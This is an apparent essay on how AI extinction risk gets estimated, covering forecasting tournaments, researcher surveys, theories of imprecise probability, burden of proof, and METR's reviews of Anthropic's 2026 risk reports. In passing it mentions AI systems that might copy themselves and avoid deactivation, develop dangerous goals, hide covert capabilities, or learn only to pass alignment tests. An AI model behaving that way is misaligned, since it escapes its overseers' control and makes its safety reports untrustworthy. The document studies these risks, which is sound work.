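The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100. People within each group also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Apart from two much lower answers, the 29 AI experts' estimates for 2100 ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near-certainty.

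For extinction from any cause by 2100, the experts gave 6% and the superforecasters 1%. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, at one point mistakenly gives these as the figures for AI. The groups were proportionally closer on a less extreme event, the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, which the experts gave a 20% chance by 2100 and the superforecasters 9%.

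*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports "minimal convergence" between the participants after months of argument. Some of the difference between the experts and the superforecasters probably existed before anyone joined. Of the experts, 42% had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

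The tournament's most worried participants also made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, though not about the next few years, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. One possible reason is that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when nobody can check the forecast soon. Estimators who weighed the evidence impartially would have less reason to be extreme only in their long-range forecasts.

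### From 5% to one in 15 million

The college graduates' median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the organisers first showed respondents from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then asked for estimates in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The median estimate for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

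| Event by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Moving a person's estimate from 5% to 1 in 15 million would take 19.6 bits of evidence. The AI experts and the superforecasters differ by about 3 bits on extinction by AI.

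The organisers changed two things at once, so we can't tell from the result how much each contributed. The format may have mattered because people usually use percentages for fairly likely events, such as a party winning an election, and "1 in X" for rare ones, such as winning a lottery. A person who considers extinction "possible but very unlikely" might express that as 1% in one format and 1 in a million in the other. Someone who sticks to whole percentages can't go below 1% without saying zero.

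The examples may also have pulled the answers down. The median of 1 in 15 million is close to the 1 in 10 million given for a newborn becoming president, as we would expect if people picked a comparably remote event and then adjusted a little. But people also learned from the examples what small probabilities mean, and someone who had never thought about the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million might have had good reason to revise their answer.

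A better test would use four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in the "1 in X" format. Within each pair, one group would see examples of rare events and the other would see common ones, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6). If the format caused the low answers, the two "1 in X" groups would give similarly low answers, but if the examples caused them, the low answers would come from the two groups that saw rare events.

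The lower figure is also hard to accept as a considered estimate. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, a 1 in 15 million chance is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. At that rate humanity could expect to last for more than a billion years. Few people who thought about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would be that confident. The survey is strong evidence that most of these respondents had no stable probability in mind, so it gives little support to either number.

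Experts' and superforecasters' answers would probably shift less than the public's, because many of the experts had thought about their estimates for years and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. But even a shift a thousand times smaller than the public's would divide their estimates by several hundred, turning the AI experts' 3% into less than 1 in 10,000. Karger told Rodriguez that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

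### How accurate the tournament's forecasters were

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, because their case relied on earlier research in which trained forecasters outperformed experts.

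The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, which are set for the leading competition for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by the end of that year, and the experts 8.6%. Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the result came more than a decade earlier than other forecasters had predicted in 2021.

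Someone who thought extinction by 2030 or 2050 was unlikely because AI would advance slowly should therefore raise their estimates for those dates. How much they should raise them depends on how dangerous they think advanced AI would be, which the Olympiad result doesn't settle.

We also can't choose between the groups by looking for the best individual forecasters. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it didn't clearly beat extending past trends. Simple rules like that did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster could score well on those questions by expecting little to change, but that expectation would be badly wrong if AI caused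 a sudden break with the past.

### Why the sceptics and the worried stayed apart

In April and May 2023, after the tournament, the institute ran its adversarial collaboration, this time choosing people because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

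A sceptical group and a worried group estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse so deep that for a million years the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because of the attention politicians and the public had begun giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

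The Forecasting Research Institute considered four explanations for the remaining gap.

**Poor engagement.** Perhaps the participants didn't understand one another. The evidence was moderately against this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

If the groups disagreed because they had different expectations for the next few years, events by 2030 should bring their estimates closer together. One of the best questions for testing this was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. The sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance, though they would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. Participants expected the answer to this question to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

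There was substantial support for the idea that the two groups disagreed because they had different expectations for the long run. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about how long AI would take to go far beyond that, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

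The sceptics and the worried group had different views of the world in general. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

The last explanation is again the choice of reference class, which eight weeks of discussion gave neither group a reason to change. Social influence may also play a part. For both groups, one of the most informative future events was whether people they respected would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because such a change would indicate new evidence, but it could also reflect a wish to agree with friends.

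The two groups' median estimates for the next thousand years were close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Rodriguez took this to mean that the sceptics weren't confident things would go well, and only expected them to take longer to go wrong. But the longer period can't explain the figures by itself. At a constant yearly risk, the sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 would grow to only about 1.5% over a thousand years, and the worried group's 20% would grow to about 94%. So the worried group must expect the danger to fall if humanity survives this century, while the sceptics must either expect it to rise later or think most of it lies in outcomes short of extinction.

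The thousand-year question also covered a much broader set of harms, which the institute divided into several outcomes, including extinction that AI causes intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse. Fox and Clemen's business school experiment suggests that people would give a higher total if they estimated each bad outcome separately than if they gave one estimate for all of them, especially if they had no firm opinion about the year 3000. Part of the sceptics' 30% could come from this, though nobody has tested it by asking them for a single estimate.

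Even the sceptics' low figures for this century didn't mean indifference. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 of them and used several wordings for its question about extinction, putting each to a different group:

| What AI researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
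|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The second event is one way in which the first could happen, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Mentioning a loss of control may have made the danger easier to imagine. The doubling also exaggerates the difference, since the means differ by only about a fifth. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if slightly more than half of a group answers 5% or less, a few people moving up can shift the median to 10%.

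Adding a 100-year limit hardly changed the answers. The researchers may have thought that almost all the danger lay within the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the date.

In the first row, the mean (16%) is about three times the median (5%) because a minority gave very high answers. Quoting the median as what AI researchers believe gives the middle respondent's answer, while quoting the mean gives that minority much more influence. Both figures also depend on who replied. Only 17% of the researchers contacted for AI Impacts' 2022 survey took part, and worried people may have been more willing to answer.

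Field's 2025 survey had a similar problem, with replies from about 10% of the 1,090 people he contacted. When he asked how far respondents agreed with various statements, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements, since the figures add up to 120%. A person can consistently think that a danger is exaggerated and still worth working on. A journalist could use the first figure to report that most experts are worried, or the second to report that a large share think the fears are overblown.

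The answers also varied by profession. Respondents rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, with 5 meaning strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Only about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, so a survey with more of them would have found considerably more concern.

Experts on the more recent LEAP panel answered a question about AI directly killing more than 10% of humanity, which is closer to the tournament's question about catastrophe than to its question about extinction. We therefore can't compare their answers with the tournament's extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38% to find out whether opinions about extinction have changed since 2022.

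### A scale with seven boxes

In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after the event. Kestin and Soares adapted AI Impacts' first wording, but asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose one of seven ranges (under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%) instead of writing a number.

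Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median of 5%. Afterwards it rose to the 60–80% range. The average, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Kestin and Soares give several possible reasons for the gap, including the extra assumption, the different answer format, the progress in AI since 2023 and the fact that the audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. The increase during the evening is also hard to interpret, because people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while among the ten who considered themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

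The seven ranges may also have affected the answers. If people had picked among them at random, the average would have been exactly 50%, and four in seven, or 57%, would have chosen a range starting at 40% or higher. Before the event, the actual average was 50.5% and the actual share was 57%. These results are about what we would see if nobody in the room had an opinion, but they don't show that anyone guessed. A worried audience could easily produce the same figures, and because the ranges are symmetrical around 50%, any balanced set of answers has that average.

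Only one of the seven ranges was below 5%, and it was labeled "very unlikely or impossible". The AI experts' estimate of 3% from the tournament, the superforecasters' 0.38% and the public's 1 in 30 million would all have fallen in that range.

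## Ranges instead of a single starting probability

A change of wording and a few examples moved the college graduates' estimate of extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million. When someone's opinion is that unsettled, it seems more honest to give a range, such as 1% to 50%, than a single number. But a range is harder to use, so we should first ask whether the starting point will matter. If enough evidence arrives, people who start with very different probabilities will end up agreeing, and they won't need to settle which starting point was right.

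### When evidence makes the starting point irrelevant

The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the standard result in 1962. Suppose Petra and Quinn watch the same endless series of observations and update by Bayes' theorem. P stands for Petra's probabilities and Q for Quinn's. After n observations, their disagreement is the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event A:

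dₙ = largest value of |P(A, given the first n observations) − Q(A, given the first n observations)|

If Quinn gives zero probability to everything that Petra gives zero, a condition called absolute continuity, then dₙ is certain to shrink to zero under Quinn's probabilities. If Petra also gives zero to everything that Quinn gives zero, this is certain under both people's probabilities. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the theorem in both one-way and two-way forms. The two-way condition means that the two people agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) explain in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*.

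Suppose Petra gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance, Quinn gives it zero, and they agree about everything else. Quinn is sure that Petra will eventually agree, while Petra thinks there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe will prove Quinn wrong. No evidence short of the catastrophe can change Quinn's estimate, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long agreement takes. Suppose Petra and Quinn both believe that AI will cause a catastrophe on 1 January 2040 or never, and that everything before that date will look the same either way. Petra gives the catastrophe 1% and Quinn gives it 90%. They meet every condition of the theorem, but nothing they see before that date will bring their estimates any closer, and on that date they will agree completely.

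Evidence about AI is probably better than that, but it may still be too weak. Suppose this year's news is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Petra's odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%, and Quinn's go from 9:1 to 18:1, or about 95%. The gap between them grows from 89 percentage points to 93.

| Combined likelihood ratio | Petra, starting at 1% | Quinn, starting at 90% |
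|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 95% |
| 10 | 9% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99.99% |

To reach the last row, they would need about ten years of independent evidence as strong as this year's, all pointing the same way.

*Convergence of opinions* (2023) gives a betting version of the theorem. If two forecasters' predictions don't converge, someone can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against that person's forecasts. This test is useful when bets pay out regularly, but if Petra and Quinn disagree only about what will happen in 2040, nobody can win a bet against either of them before then.

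### Rival models that predict the same history

An essay from February 2026, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, makes a stronger claim. Its author argues that even an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't find a single correct probability for a catastrophe like this. The author calls a probability "canonical" if it stays about the same across all reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, because astronomers constantly collect data on orbits that bear directly on it. The argument that AI catastrophe is different has four steps:

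1. One framework implies that AI development will probably end in catastrophe, and another implies that it will probably end well.
2. Both predict the history of AI so far equally well.
3. The likelihood ratio of that history is therefore about 1.
4. The posterior odds are therefore about the same as the prior odds, so a person's estimate mostly reflects the framework they started with.

The author gives two examples of such frameworks. A paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building AGI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and a parable by Yudkowsky mocks the paper by imagining an asteroid that might bring immortality. Bostrom's paper considers chances of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without defending any one of them, so the two examples are not rival estimates.

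According to the essay, averaging over many models doesn't avoid the problem, because if we weight models by simplicity, the weights depend on the language we use to describe them. Suppose the pessimistic models put the risk at 80% and the optimistic ones at 2%. If one person's language favours the pessimistic models by 10 bits and another's favours the optimistic ones by 10 bits, their averages are about 80% and 2%, so averaging hardly reduces their disagreement. If each language favours its own side by only one bit, the averages are 54% and 28%. The argument therefore requires a large difference between the languages people actually use to describe the models, which the essay assumes without measuring.

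New evidence may not help if people disagree about what it means. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many previously unknown security flaws. Someone with Yudkowsky's framework might conclude that AI is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and raise their estimate. Someone with the other framework might expect the scare to push governments to act, and lower theirs.

Petra's and Quinn's odds differ by a factor of 891, or about 10 bits. If each year's events narrowed the gap by one bit, they would agree after about 10 years. If events narrow it by one bit in 60% of years and widen it by one bit in the other 40%, the gap shrinks by an average of only 0.2 bits a year, and agreement takes about 50 years on average. If events widen it more often than they narrow it, the gap will probably keep growing and never close.

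The author's second argument is about definitions. People often define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but nobody can confirm in a limited time that a loss is permanent, since humanity might recover later. Any workable test has to produce a result by some date, so it will misclassify some futures. This is a problem for phrases like "permanent disempowerment", but not for a question such as whether humans will be extinct by 2100, which will have a definite answer by then.

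### Whether ordinary evidence can settle it

One commenter on the essay gave the example of a planet that no meteor has ever hit. Its inhabitants see a Moon-sized one heading straight for them, and they know enough physics to predict the result. The commenter thinks the everyday world likewise contains more than enough evidence about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to overcome any prior about AI. People who argue about AI risk already use such evidence when they question each other's models. To show that an answer is possible in principle, the commenter added that an ideal reasoner could simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence.

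The author answered that the inhabitants know how meteors work, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself. A large amount of data is useless if both sides predicted all of it. The author also thinks the simulation doesn't help, because even unlimited computing power can't show which simulation matches our world.

Ordinary evidence can test parts of each model. The growth of computing power and the pace of algorithmic improvement showed that Cotra's median date of about 2050 was too late. People can also study whether training produces deceptive systems, or how quickly governments respond to accidents, without waiting for a catastrophe.

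The essay also overstates its case when it claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave people's priors unchanged. Someone who expected a constant 1% risk each year would have put the chance of such a record at only about 1 in 23,000. The record would leave a prior unchanged only if the prior rested on a theory such as that AI systems will behave well until they are powerful enough to win.

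For the next few years, the author's conclusion seems closer to the truth, even though the commenter may be right about an ideal reasoner. The participants in the adversarial collaboration found no short-term question whose answer they expected to close much of the gap between their estimates. The author suggests that rivals agree in advance on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself, and on which way each event would move their estimates.

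### Credences as sets of probabilities

If the evidence won't settle the matter soon, we could stop requiring a single prior. On this approach, a person's credence is a set of probabilities, such as every number from 1% to 50%. We update on new evidence by applying Bayes' theorem to each number in the set. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 turns 1% to 50% into 9% to 91%, a wider range. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 turns the original range into 91% to 99.9%.

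Using a range differs from assigning a probability to each possible level of risk. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50% can average the two and act on 25.5%, but someone whose credence is the whole range from 1% to 50% has no weights for calculating an average.

A person with a single probability and a person with a range would accept different prices for the same bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AI causes a catastrophe, and the holder could still collect. A person with a credence of 10% would buy it for anything less than 10 cents and sell it for anything more. A cautious person with a range of 1% to 50% would buy it for less than 1 cent, sell it for more than 50 cents, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

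When the baseline is a range, only estimates outside it need special evidence. If the range includes 10% and stops at 50%, an estimate of 10% is neither too high nor too low. But a critic who calls an estimate of 90% overconfident has to justify the 50% limit.

The statistician Peter Walley proposed a way to choose the ends in 1996. Suppose an event has happened n times in N trials. Let t be the probability a person gave it beforehand, and let s be the number of imaginary trials that this opinion is worth. The probability that the event happens on the next trial is then

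(n + s·t) / (N + s)

Walley let t take every value between 0 and 1 instead of choosing one. This gives a range from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). If the event has never happened, the range is from 0 to s/(N + s). With s = 2 and 8 trials, that is 0 to 20%. Laplace's rule, which amounts to setting t at 1/2, gives the midpoint, 10%.

| Trials without the event | Range if s = 1 | Range if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
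| 0 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 8 | 0 to 11% | 0 to 20% |
| 80 | 0 to 1.2% | 0 to 2.4% |

Walley's rule has the advantage of giving the same range however we divide the outcomes. Someone who lists two outcomes might set t at 1/2, and someone who lists ten might set it at 1/10, but the range already includes both. The rule therefore avoids partition dependence, which no method of assigning equal shares can do.

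Using a range doesn't avoid the choice of comparison class. We still have to decide whether humanity has survived 8 dangerous inventions or 80. If only superhuman AI counts as a trial, there have been no trials and the range is 0 to 100%. We also have to choose the value of s, though Walley recommended keeping it between 1 and 2. The lower end of the range stays at zero until the first catastrophe happens.

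### Objections to ranges

A person who knows nothing might start with the full range of probabilities between 0 and 1, but evidence would never narrow that range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises a prior of 1% to 91%, but raises a prior of one in a billion only to one in a million. Every probability between 0 and 1 is still the posterior for some prior in the range, so the updated range is as wide as the original.

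Walley's range for the next trial does narrow, because he limits the weight of each prior. A prior with the weight of two imaginary trials has little effect after 80 real ones. For a single event with no trials, we can avoid the problem only by cutting off the ends of the range, for instance at 0.1% and 90%. That requires judging which starting probabilities are unreasonable, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about this too.

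Roger White, who also defended the principle of indifference against the cube factory, objected to ranges in 2010 with a puzzle about a coin:

1. You have no idea whether some claim is true, so your credence in it is the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend knows the answer.
2. The friend takes a fair coin, writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side, and writes the other on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads.
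3. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%.
4. The coin lands with the claim facing up. It has therefore landed heads exactly if the claim is true.
5. Your credence in heads must now equal your credence in the claim.

Updating each probability in the set leaves the claim's range at 0 to 100% and widens the probability of heads from 50% to that same range. The same would have happened if the denial had landed facing up, so you knew before the toss that looking at the coin would make you give up your 50% credence in heads. White thinks this is absurd, and that a person with no evidence either way should have a credence of 50%. A defender of ranges can answer that the writing ties the coin to a question you know nothing about. That answer is coherent, but it means that a person's credences can become less precise whatever they learn.

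The philosopher Adam Elga gave an argument about money in the same year. Suppose a person's credence in some claim is the range from 10% to 80%, and somebody offers two bets, one right after the other:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Average at 10% | Average at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | lose $10 | win $15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Second bet | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
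| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Each bet looks bad at one end of the range, so a cautious person may turn both down. But taking both guarantees $5, and anyone with a single credence would accept at least one of them. A defender of ranges can say that the person should plan for both bets together, or should accept the second after refusing the first. Elga replied that refusing the first bet doesn't change what the second one is worth, so it shouldn't change whether to take it. This is a strong objection to accepting only bets that look good across the whole range, but a weaker one to using ranges to describe evidence, because a person could hold a range and still pick one number from it whenever they have to act.

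The May 2026 exchange about counting AI goals included a simpler bet. One participant had suggested that deep ignorance might not correspond to any probability. The other asked them to imagine that superintelligence arrives in a separate reality, where it can't affect us but we learn what happened. They would win a billion dollars if it didn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it did. Refusing the bet seems absurd, and according to the argument, accepting it shows that they have a probability after all.

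We can infer very little about that probability from someone accepting the bet, though. The bet is worth taking if the chance of survival is more than about 1 in 100 billion, so someone whose range for catastrophe is 1% to 50% would take it, and so would someone with a single credence of 99.9%. The bet is a problem only for someone whose range extends to certain catastrophe. The first participant's answer fits a narrower range, since they would take very lopsided bets but would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds.

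### Belief, Plausibility and a half-seen die

Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a different pair of numbers in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for policymakers. Lohn starts with a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank, and asks what the chance of rolling a star is.

- **Belief** counts only the evidence for a star. We know of one star among the six sides, so it is 1/6, or 17%.
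- **Plausibility** is whatever remains after we remove the evidence against a star. Two sides are blank, so it is 4/6, or 67%.
- **Probability**, in Lohn's calculation, is 1/3, because one of the three sides we have seen has a star.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance. If we could see every side of the die, all three numbers would be the same. Lohn records the evidence as a triplet: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates the probability as C / (C + N), which leaves ignorance out.

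The triplets show how one estimate can express very different opinions. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration began at 25%, which could mean either [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first is the opinion of people who think they know everything relevant and have strong evidence against catastrophe. The second is the opinion of people who have hardly any evidence and consider catastrophe almost entirely plausible. Lohn shows that the sceptics, at 0.1%, and the worried group, at 25%, could even have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. They would then disagree about how strong the evidence against catastrophe is and how much they don't know.

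The 1/3 for the die assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. It would also be reasonable to give each hidden side a 50% chance of having a star, which makes the answer 5/12, or 42%. The choice matters far more for the second triplet, where ignorance makes up 99.6% of the total. Leaving the ignorance out gives 25%, while splitting it equally gives 49.9%. Lohn's method separates what we know from what we don't, but turning the result into a probability still requires a baseline.

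The same thing happens when he combines experts. Suppose one expert gives 15%, another gives 20%, and their evidence is independent. The answer depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

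In the first row, each expert has some evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so the combined figure is higher than either estimate. In the other rows, both experts mostly have evidence against it. Where their evidence conflicts, Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

Lohn notes that the 4.2% matches the answer from Bayes' theorem. This holds only if the experts started at 50%, in which case their estimates of 15% and 20% are both evidence against catastrophe. If they started at 1%, the same estimates are strong evidence for it. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:99 by likelihood ratios of about 17 and 25 gives a combined probability of about 81%. A policymaker therefore has to know the experts' starting probability to combine their estimates.

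Lohn asks policymakers to go on requesting probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are useful because the answers would distinguish an expert who has ruled out most routes to disaster from one who is guessing. Lohn admits that people have had less practice in estimating Belief and Plausibility than probability, that his combination rules can give paradoxical results, and that both numbers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. Almost any disaster that nobody has studied will also have a high Plausibility, so a government can't decide which dangers deserve money from a high Plausibility alone.

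### Burden of proof as a rule for decisions

Governments have to decide whether to act even when experts can offer only a range of probabilities. Suppose a restriction on AI causes a loss of 1 unit, and would prevent a loss of 50 units if a catastrophe were otherwise coming. The restriction is worth imposing if the probability of catastrophe is above 1/50, or 2%. A range of 3% to 30% supports the restriction, and a range of 0.01% to 1% counts against it. A range of 0.1% to 20% doesn't settle the decision, because it extends both below and above 2%.

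When a range includes the 2% threshold, a burden of proof can settle the decision. If the government has to show that AI is dangerous, it can impose the restriction only when the bottom of the range is above 2%. If developers have to show that AI is safe, they can avoid the restriction only when the top of the range is below 2%. With a range of 0.1% to 20%, whichever side carries the burden loses. People who agree about the evidence can therefore still disagree about the policy, because they disagree about who should carry the burden. Assigning the burden to one side doesn't make 0.1% or 20% the right probability to believe.

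Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of justification on those who want restrictions. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, especially if the policy does significant harm and some people bear more of it than others. For example, a ban on openly releasing AI models would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open releases. Since advocates of restrictions use high estimates to justify them, Narayanan and Kapoor would check those estimates for upward bias and set aside the possibility that they are too low.

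Instead of doing nothing, they favour policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In the example above, a policy that costs only 0.02 units and prevents the same loss is worthwhile at any probability above 0.04%, so it is justified whoever has the burden of proof.

A reader objected that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader accepted their test but wanted to add a second, requiring that policies also help if the risk is high. Many cheap policies that pass the first test might fail the second because they do too little.

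One argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they create the danger. A company that builds a system it can't control exposes everyone to the risk, including people who reject its reasons for thinking the system is safe. The company also has most of the evidence. Aircraft makers already bear this burden, since they have to satisfy regulators that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers.

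But aviation regulators know how to test an aircraft. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems would work against human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. If nobody knows how to demonstrate safety, requiring a demonstration amounts to a ban, with the burdens that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify. Cotra, who now works at the evaluation group METR, thinks companies and outside investigators first need to produce and publish much more evidence. She considers the companies' current safety claims too imprecise to verify or disprove.

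### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

In August 2026, Anthropic tried to make such a case for its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the argument about misalignment in numbered claims, for instance that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

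In October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

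This review gives regulators no reason to intervene if they must first show danger. If developers must instead show safety, Anthropic passes only to the extent that its models are too weak to do much harm, and that reason will stop applying as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues could hold both that "the risk is probably low" and that "the report doesn't rule out misalignment" because the first is a belief about the risk and the second is a judgment about whether the company has proved its case.

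METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on a different danger, the use of AI to automate research and development. It found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

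A burden of proof also has to specify who must be convinced. For the October misalignment review, METR's staff could read only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government must be able to explain a restriction to the public. If so, it should also be able to explain a decision to permit a dangerous technology, which is difficult when the decision relies on such an assessment.
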